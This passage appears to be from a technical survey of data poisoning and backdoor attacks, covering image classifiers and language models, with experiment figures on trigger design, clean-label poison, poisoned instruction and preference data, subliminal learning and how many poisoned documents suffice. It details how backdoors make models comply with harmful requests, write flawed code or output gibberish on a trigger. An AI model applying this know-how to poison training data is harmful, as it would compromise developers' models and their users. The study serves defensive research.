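A backdoor, like a subpopulation attack, can lower the test score by no more than the share of test inputs it affects. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one image out of 100,000. A test set of 10,000 images then has about a 90% chance of containing no images with the trigger, in which case the backdoor does not affect the score.

Testing for triggers directly is difficult because there are so many candidates. A three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern can take 512 forms and fit in 900 positions on a 32-by-32-pixel image, which gives 460,800 possible triggers of this one simple type.

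A model can learn a backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues described a hypothetical system in which one network classifies the image, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network when the trigger is present. They then showed that a single standard network could learn to do the same job. In their digit classifier, some of the first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. Training treats a trigger like any other feature that predicts a label, and some researchers argue that triggers can't be distinguished from ordinary features without further assumptions.

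### Mislabelled images

Gu and colleagues first worked with handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened one pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies false labels. That corner was dark in every original image, so no clean test image could set off the backdoor. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

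Gu and colleagues then trained a traffic sign detector on 8,612 images of American signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The poisoned detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed limit signs. With the yellow square, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. With the bomb, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a developer who checked each class separately could have noticed. They also tested one physical sign, a stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

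In the final experiment, a user retrains the last layers of the poisoned detector to recognise Swedish signs. The trigger then lowers accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a clean network. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop, but that required the attacker to also strengthen the backdoor by editing the network's weights. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network and hands it over, and in some of the digit runs they also had to change the training settings, so their results do not show what an attacker could do with poisoned data alone.

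Chen and colleagues removed this advantage. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add samples. The victim was a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the attacker wanted it to mistake them for somebody else. In the simplest version, the trigger is one photograph of the attacker, and the poison consists of slightly noisy copies under the other person's name. To make a trigger that works on any face, Chen and colleagues blended a pattern $k$ into the image:

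$$T(x)=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training images, so that people overlook the pattern, and a larger one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, a pattern an attacker could imitate by wearing similar glasses.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
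| One photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% | 97.50–97.85% |
| Random pattern, $\alpha=0.2$ in training and 0.5 in use | 115 | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, fully visible | 57 | about 90% | 97.50–98.00% |
| Large black-framed glasses, $\alpha=0.2$ in training and 1 in use | 57 | 7.25% | 97.50–98.00% |

A clean model was 97.83% accurate, and the success rate with a wrong key was 0% for every type of trigger. The last row shows how much the success rate depends on the choice of pattern. When Chen and colleagues used the random pattern at a strength of $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 0.5, the success rate fell from 97.43% to 1.83%, so a success rate means little unless the trigger's strength is stated.

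The 57 poisoned images are less than 0.01% of the training set, but on average they make up about a tenth of the images under the target's name, because the set has only about 470 images per person.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends from five angles, wearing real glasses. They trained the model on photographs of four friends and on digitally edited images, then tested the backdoor on the fifth. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded every time for two of the friends after 40 poisoned images. For the others, the success rate stayed below 100% even after 200.

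### Backdoors with correct labels

These attacks leave mislabelled images in the training set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that 75 mislabelled images, 0.15% of CIFAR-10, were enough for a very effective backdoor, but that such images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 highest-ranked images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many with plainly wrong labels.

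The obvious alternative is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This barely works. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class out of ten. A simple model explains why. Suppose a classifier computes the probability of the target label as $p=\sigma(w_s s+w_t t)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $s$ stands for the visible content and $t$ for the trigger. With the usual loss, the gradient for the trigger's weight is

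$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t}=-(1-p)\,t$$

If the picture obviously shows a bird, $p$ is already about 0.99, and training increases the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to 0.01. If the content is misleading and $p$ is only 0.1, the increase is proportional to 0.9, which is ninety times as large.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to move a picture slightly towards another class. The other computed an adversarial example against a separate network, changing the image's 3,072 colour values by about 5 brightness levels on average. The images still looked correctly labelled to a person. With 75 such images, the second method had a success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

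During training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them. Adding heavy noise to make an image harder to classify did not work. Turner and colleagues suggest that the network then learns to use the trigger only when nothing else in the image is recognizable, and ignores it in clear images.

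The attack had other limits. A fainter trigger required about 300 poisoned images. Random cropping and mirroring disabled a trigger in one corner, but copying it into all four corners solved this and even raised the success rate. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the network could no longer recognise that class without the trigger, which an ordinary test would have revealed.

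*Narcissus* (2022) reports a later clean-label backdoor that poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires only representative examples of the target class. But clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poisoning rate than those with false labels and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The same is true for text. Fendley and colleagues cite an attack that reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of a data set with false labels, but needed 1.5% with correct ones. However, clean-label poison resembles legitimate data closely enough to pass label checks and simple statistical filters, which is why *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts it among the most troublesome threats.

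### Poisoned instructions

Language models learn to follow instructions from examples that often come from outside contributors. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who contributes 20 to 400 of these examples. The examples were meant to make the model judge any text containing a certain person's name (the trigger) as positive, even if the text was hateful or threatening.

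Wan and colleagues chose the poison using the same gradient as above, with $t$ now the number of times the name occurs. The most effective sample repeats the name often and has a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. Computing gradients through a model with 11 billion weights would have taken too much computation, so they searched existing texts for ones that met both conditions, using another language model to estimate how positive each text sounded. The best poison is a very negative text labelled as positive if the attacker can use false labels, or a barely positive text if the labels must be correct.

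Wan and colleagues poisoned five of the ten data sets used to train the model, and tested it on thirteen other tasks. When the poisoned examples had false labels, models with 3 and 11 billion weights misjudged nearly 100% of negative texts containing the name, and their ordinary accuracy did not change. The backdoor worked on kinds of text and questions that the attacker had never poisoned. In a second attack, the name made the model give useless answers, such as a single letter, to requests for a translation or a summary.

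The ten data sets had only about 500 samples each, so 100 poisoned samples made up about 2% of the total. Because the trigger was a name, people who wrote about that person would set off the backdoor without meaning to. This makes the attack similar to a subpopulation attack, and the attacker needs no access to the model's later inputs.

Wan and colleagues attacked models that classify text. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) extended such attacks to open-ended questions, which have no correct labels. Fendley and colleagues describe two further attacks. In one, between 100 and 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model on topics those answers did not cover. In the other, the trigger made the model respond as if the attacker had added a hidden instruction to the user's request, such as to describe a certain politician negatively.

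Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion weights made the attacker's intended errors more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Fendley and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes were equally vulnerable at the same poisoning rate, so the effect of size may depend on the attack.

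### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can also poison the human comparisons that train a reward model. If a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for a request $x$, the developer trains the reward model $r$ to score $a$ higher, usually by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)$$

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an attacker who is one of the people comparing a model's answers to produce its training data. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to favour harmful answers whenever the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning can train the assistant to give them. The backdoor is meant to make the assistant comply with harmful requests in general, so the attacker could later add the trigger to one that was never in the training data.

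Fendley and colleagues report that Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model but needed to poison at least 5% of the data for the whole attack to succeed, which may be impractical. One likely reason is that the poison has to affect both the reward model and the assistant trained with it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the assistant produces, so the assistant also has to encounter the trigger during training and produce a harmful answer.

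Later, Baumgärtner and colleagues found cases where 1% was enough to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. This payload is much milder than compliance with any harmful request, so it doesn't show that 1% would have been enough for Rando and Tramèr's attack. Preference training can also weaken a backdoor from an earlier stage. Fendley and colleagues cite a study in which it greatly reduced the effect of poisoned instructions.

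### Poison that never shows the behaviour

In all the language attacks described so far, someone reading the poisoned samples could find both the trigger and an example of the payload. Attackers can hide one or both. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words but still make the trained model respond to the trigger. It also describes an image attack that uses feature collision to make the network represent ordinary pictures similarly to triggered ones, so the trigger never has to appear in the training set.

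Bouaziz and colleagues applied this idea to pretraining in *Winter Soldier*, an ICLR 2026 conference paper. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response and kept both out of the training text. They then used gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had used on images, to find other text whose effect on the weights resembled that of training on the secret pair. The attack required poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

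The purpose was defensive, since the owner of a data set could add such text and later test whether somebody had trained a model on it. The test checks whether the secret response ranks unusually high among the model's predictions. Bouaziz and colleagues could rule out chance with a p-value below $10^{-55}$, but this is weaker evidence than a model that reliably writes out the response. Text found by this kind of optimisation also tends to look like a jumble of tokens, so a filter for low-quality text might remove it.

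In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that ordinary-looking data can pass a trait from one model to another, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

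A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

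$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument covers one small step with access to the teacher's full outputs, while the experiments used many steps and only the numbers that the teacher wrote. The argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, so the effect should fail there, and in the experiments the trait generally did not pass between different base models. It also didn't pass when the student read the numbers in its input without training on them. Cloud and colleagues' traits had no trigger, so they were not backdoors, but the training data would pass an inspection for bad content.

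Betley and colleagues hid the behaviour differently in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, also from 2025, by relying on what a model already knows. In the Terminator films, the robot is a killer in the first and a protector in later ones. The researchers trained a model on the protector's kind goals, then told it that the year was the one in which the first film takes place. The model adopted the killer's goals. Neither that year nor any hostile goal had been in the training data, so the model had inferred both the trigger and the payload. Other years serve as the similar triggers of the third measurement, since the model behaved kindly in the years it had trained on.

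In another test, the triggers were codes, each corresponding to an American president, and the model had to work out the codes for presidents left out of the training data. It succeeded in only some training runs. An attacker who relies on this kind of inference cannot be sure the backdoor will form, and a model that knows nothing about the films or the presidents could not make the inference.

### What studies leave unmeasured

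Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models. The most common topics were how well the poisoned data or model escapes detection (39 papers) and whether the attack survives defences (35). Fewer papers examined how the result depends on the amount of poison (28), whether the backdoor survives further fine-tuning (23), whether it carries over to new tasks (20), or clean-label poison (15). Many papers also don't state whether the attacker knows what the victim will use the model for, so readers have to work this out from the experiments.

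The review defines seven measures for comparing attacks, but none of them covers how a model responds to a trigger that is similar to the attacker's but not the same. This gap matters more for language than for images. Some attacks on language models use a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger, because a strange word would stand out. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the backdoor responds only to the attacker's chosen style or also to many ordinary users who happen to write in a similar way.

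Fendley and colleagues also found almost no research on poisoning by deletion, where an attacker removes samples instead of adding or changing them. Developers routinely delete documents they consider harmful or useless, so an attacker who could influence what they delete might change what a model learns without leaving a poisoned sample to find.

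## How much poisoned data is needed

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on whether the aim is a backdoor, a false belief about one subject or a general loss of quality, because clean data counteracts these to very different degrees. A larger training set hinders only attacks that need to poison a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a larger set helps the attacker, because it offers more places to insert them.

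### Attacks measured as a share of the data

Early work on poisoned pretraining data measured the poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch and let the attacker control 0.1% of the training tokens. Three attacks used a trigger meant to make the model output gibberish, repeat private text from its input, or comply with harmful requests. Another attack had no trigger and taught the model to favor one product over another or to get a fact wrong. Every attack except the one for harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted through post-training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

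Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% was therefore always 100 million tokens, and 0.001% was always one million, so their results are consistent with an attack needing either a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the training data.

### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They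 added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations, and trained every version three times from different random starts, for a total of 72 models.

The payload was again gibberish. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for improbable text. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack because the text was then visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

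The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is a tiny share of the data:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}}\approx 0.00016\%\qquad\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}}=0.0035\%$$

The left-hand figure is for the largest model and the right-hand one for the smallest. The table's last column gives the number of such documents an attacker would have to place to reach Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%.

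| Weights | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because the experiment tested only three counts of poisoned documents, it places the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250. The threshold could shift within that range as models grow without changing any of the outcomes. Results during training give finer evidence. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, and in the runs with 500 documents the ranges for all sizes overlapped. In the extra runs on the two smaller models, a fourfold change in the amount of clean data made little difference when model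 size stayed the same.

The older results look closer to the newer ones when the poisoned data is counted in tokens rather than as a share of the training data. The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues succeeded corresponds to one million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured it before.

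The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The NIST taxonomy gives the example of a model with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens. If 250 documents were also enough to poison that model, the poisoning rate would be about 0.000004%, but the model is 40 times larger than any in the experiment. The training runs were also short by commercial standards, at 10 to 40 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run.

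### Switching language

Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can trigger, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model continue an English text in German. They would have preferred to study compliance with harmful requests, but a model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text even without a backdoor, so the backdoor's effect can be seen only after safety training. A switch to German is easy to detect at any stage of training, and a more capable model does not score higher merely because it writes better.

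To save computation, the researchers resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much poison each of those contained. At all these rates, the attack succeeded about equally often after the model had trained on the same number of poisoned samples.

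The distribution of poisoned samples among batches did make some difference, as the model needed more of them when the poisoned batches were denser. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so 1,024 poisoned samples can make up half of each of two batches or a tenth of each of ten. Spreading them over ten batches gives the model five times as many steps to learn from. An attacker on the web cannot control how samples are batched, but scattered documents naturally produce the more efficient arrangement.

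In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia that had already been trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches and trained them on fully poisoned batches. All three had a strong backdoor after four poisoned batches. Four batches contain 4,096 samples, far more than 250, so the near-constant number of samples needed depends on the payload and training set-up. More complicated payloads may need even more poison. In a 2026 experiment on AI agents, 2,500 poisoned documents gave a success rate of only 1.4%.

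Souly and colleagues also tested whether a trigger similar to the real one would activate the backdoor. It sometimes did just after the poisoning, but after further training on clean data the model ignored it almost completely. This helps an attacker who poisons early, because the later training makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to find by accident. The poisoning hardly changed ordinary performance, and a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight standard benchmarks.

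### Poisoned fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of other samples mixed with the poisoned ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had a minimal effect on the attack success rate. In one run with 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar trigger.

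They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They then had a program search for a simple formula that fitted these results. With $s$ for the success rate, $m$ for the poison count and $n$ for the size of the training set, it found

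$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{m}},\quad b\approx 0.9\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad m=\frac{1}{\ln(1/b)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/s)}\right)$$

The required count grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. For a success rate of 80%, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the count by about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the equation summarizes their measurements but is a poor basis for predictions about much larger sets. For the Pythia runs, the best fit did not depend on the amount of clean data.

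The training settings affected the number of poisoned samples needed more than the clean data did. On 1,000 samples, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90. A poison count is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

### Why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little

A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learns about the trigger from poisoned samples. In the simple classifier from the discussion of clean-label backdoors, the gradient for the trigger's weight was proportional to $t$, the variable representing the trigger. A clean sample has $t=0$, so it doesn't change that weight.

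Now suppose that $m$ of $n$ training samples are poisoned and that training passes over the data once in batches of $B$. There are $n/B$ steps, and on average a share $m/n$ of each batch is poisoned. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and each poisoned sample pushes the trigger's weight by about $g$, the total movement is

$$\underbrace{\frac{n}{B}}_{\text{steps}}\cdot\;\eta\;\cdot\underbrace{\frac{m}{n}}_{\text{share}}\cdot\; g=\frac{\eta\,m\,g}{B}$$

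The size of the training set cancels out of the formula because a larger set makes the poison rarer in each batch but proportionally increases the number of batches. The formula also implies that a higher learning rate should reduce the count needed. This happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the count changed by a factor of 4.5 rather than 16. The formula doesn't explain why each poisoned example has less effect when a batch contains many of them. The reason may be that the usual optimisers for large models rescale each step, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the weights five times as far.

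Souly and colleagues also found that clean training can weaken a finished backdoor, which would not happen if clean text had no effect on the trigger's weight. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. In a run that started from the copy with 142,000 clean batches, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. Backdoors that had all started near 100% success declined at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but they had too few cases to say why. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. A real network has no separate weight for the trigger. The weights that carry the backdoor are also used for other things, so training on clean text gradually changes them.

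Clean data can also train a model against the behavior that the poison teaches. Souly and colleagues tested this with a stand-in for safety training, teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such samples were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. By comparison, mixing 100,000 ordinary samples with the poison had made little difference.

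In the Llama experiment, the fine-tuning set contained harmful requests with refusals, which oppose the payload, but Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned samples. When they made the set a hundred times larger, they added only harmless instructions. The result therefore shows that harmless data doesn't dilute the backdoor. It doesn't show how many poisoned samples an attacker would need if the developer added a hundred times as many refusals, as a developer worried about safety might. Souly and colleagues stress that they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

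### Facts that clean data contradicts

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim about a medicine faces more opposition, because true statements about the same medicine are already in the training text. Suppose the corpus states the truth $c$ times and the attacker adds the false version $m$ times in similar contexts. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the false version, its total loss on these statements is

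$$-m\ln p-c\ln(1-p),\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad p=\frac{m}{m+c}$$

With 10,000 true statements, the attacker needs about 1,100 false ones to bring $p$ to 10%. If the developer collects twenty times as much text of the same kind, the corpus will contain 200,000 true statements and the attacker will need about 22,000 false ones. As with Nightshade's pictures, the result depends on the poisoning rate within the subject. For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, $c=0$ and the best value of $p$ is 1 however large the corpus is, so the attacker only needs enough samples for training to bring $p$ close to 1.

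This calculation treats the model as a table of frequencies. Real models also generalise from related facts and may give more weight to text that resembles a reliable source, so an attacker could need more or less poisoned data than calculated. Still, the calculation suggests that a fixed number of poisoned documents should not be enough to change facts that many documents state correctly, while an obscure subject could be nearly as easy to poison as a trigger.

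In 2025, Alber and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this kind of attack in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training data set, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

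This rate is about six times the share that the 250 backdoor documents had in the training data of the 13-billion-weight model, and less than a third of their share for the smallest model. But the misinformation only made harmful answers somewhat more common, whereas the backdoor turned the model's output into gibberish when the trigger was present. This difference is roughly what one would expect if true statements in the training data counteract false ones, although it could also reflect how the two studies measured success.

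The 0.001% figure also doesn't give the poison's share of the text on its subject, which the calculation above requires. If genuine text on one medical subject made up 0.01% of the tokens, an attacker who put all the poison there would have supplied about 9% of the training text on that subject. A successful attack at 0.001% of the whole corpus is therefore consistent with needing either a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the text on the subject. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to hold the number of false articles constant, add true ones, and see whether the harm declined.

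The attack without a trigger by Zhang and colleagues leaves the same question open. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and always taught the wrong answer to the factual ones. The effect persisted through post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which by the formula above requires $m>c$. With up to 100 million poisoned tokens for 100 comparisons, the false statements could plausibly have outnumbered the true ones on most of them.

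### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and its training set together. Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but the additional clean data may make the backdoor harder to learn, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To isolate the effect of size, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same data in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned. They trained for five passes over each set.

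Bowen and colleagues tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, politically slanted answers about one politician, and code with a security flaw meant to appear only when the request mentioned a certain year. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. The evidence was suggestive but inconclusive for the code, the only backdoor among the three. They also point out that earlier evidence was mixed. In the instruction-poisoning study by Wan and colleagues, the model with 11 billion weights was less susceptible than the smaller ones to the attack that made answers useless.

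Part of the trend may come from the scoring. For harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues used a score that rises when an answer is specific and convincing as well as compliant, because a model must be both willing and able to help before anyone can misuse it. But a large model that has lost its safeguards will write a more convincing answer than a small one, so it can score higher even if both learned equally well from the poisoned data. The switch to German does not have this problem.

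Every set had 5,000 examples, so 2% was always 100 samples, and the experiment cannot show whether the count or the rate matters. If larger models learn from less poison and clean data barely dilutes it, the number of poisoned samples needed should fall as models grow. But Souly and colleagues saw no clear fall between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and 100 documents failed even for the largest model. Perhaps clean data dilutes a backdoor just enough to cancel the effect of model size, or perhaps that effect is weaker when the poison teaches gibberish than when it teaches harmful answers, but neither study shows that larger models are safer.

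### Lowering quality overall

A general loss of quality takes much more poison, because the whole of the clean data pulls the other way. Halder and colleagues measured this loss as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate by tokens and the two models have the same design and the same amount of training. They pretrained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text. Their poison contained a trigger followed by random text or a French translation, so it was the kind of data that plants a backdoor, but they used higher rates than studies of backdoors do and tested the models without the trigger. A power law fitted the results well. Its exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and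 the length of training.

A smooth model of training predicts $a=2$. Take a single weight $\theta$ with a clean loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a poison loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac12\theta^2+\varepsilon\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\varepsilon$$

and the clean loss rises from 0 to $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. The weight moves in proportion to the poison, but it starts at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat, so small movements cost very little. Doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of weights. If $H$ and $G$ are the curvatures of the training loss and the test loss at the clean optimum, and $g$ is the gradient of the poison's loss there, then

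$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad\qquad \mathcal R(\theta_\varepsilon)-\mathcal R(\theta_0)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the loss on clean test data. The proof requires smooth losses and a valley that curves upward in every direction. An exponent such as 1.4 means that one of the assumptions has failed.

Halder and colleagues suggest that the culprit is a combination of heavy tails and a cutoff. In heavy-tailed data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the influence of extreme examples to some level $\tau$. A low limit discards useful information and causes an error of about $\tau^{-\beta}$, while a high one lets the poison do more harm, about $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the data. The best compromise makes the two errors equal:

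$$\tau^{-\beta}=\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}\;\Longrightarrow\;\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{error}\sim\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The loss grows with the square of the error, so $a=2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$. For example, $a$ is 4/3 when $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. When the tails are light, $\beta$ is very large and $a$ is close to 2.

They then solved a version of linear regression exactly, in which each sample carries information about only one weight. The exponent depends on how much clean data there is per weight. For one choice of tail, it is 1 when clean data is ample and 0.5 when it is scarce, and simulations matched both values. Cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth if the exponent is 1, but only to a tenth if it is 0.5. When clean data is scarce, few clean samples carry information about any given weight, so a single poisoned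 sample can dominate it. Backdoors resist dilution for the same reason, since hardly any clean text bears on the trigger.

Extending this regression argument to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training acts as the cutoff. Training quickly adjusts the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply, but makes slow progress in the nearly flat directions, where poison can also push the weights furthest. They measured the curvature of one model with 168 million weights and found the heavy tail that their argument depends on.

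However, the argument produces a fractional exponent only if training gets longer as the poisoning rate falls, and Halder and colleagues gave the models they compared the same amount of training. For a fixed length, their approximation contains only terms in $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. The term in $\varepsilon$ appears because training stops partway down the valley, where the ground still slopes. Over a limited range of rates, the sum of these two terms can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues deal with this mismatch by assuming that their training runs happened to be about as long as the theory requires, and they leave the link to real training as an open question.

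Whatever its cause, a law of this kind would explain why a backdoor barely affects benchmark scores. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model amount to a poisoning rate 6,250 times lower than 1%. They would do 6,250 times less damage to general quality than a 1% rate if the exponent is 1, and about 39 million times less if it is 2. These are extrapolations, and Halder and colleagues caution that the exponent may change at very low rates.

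## How poisoned data enters a training set and survives later training

Souly and colleagues placed their 250 poisoned documents in the training data themselves. An outside attacker can only publish material and hope that a crawler collects it, the developer's filters keep it, the model learns from it, and the learned behaviour survives post-training. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, partly because testing them together would mean poisoning the public web.

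### Buying an address on the list

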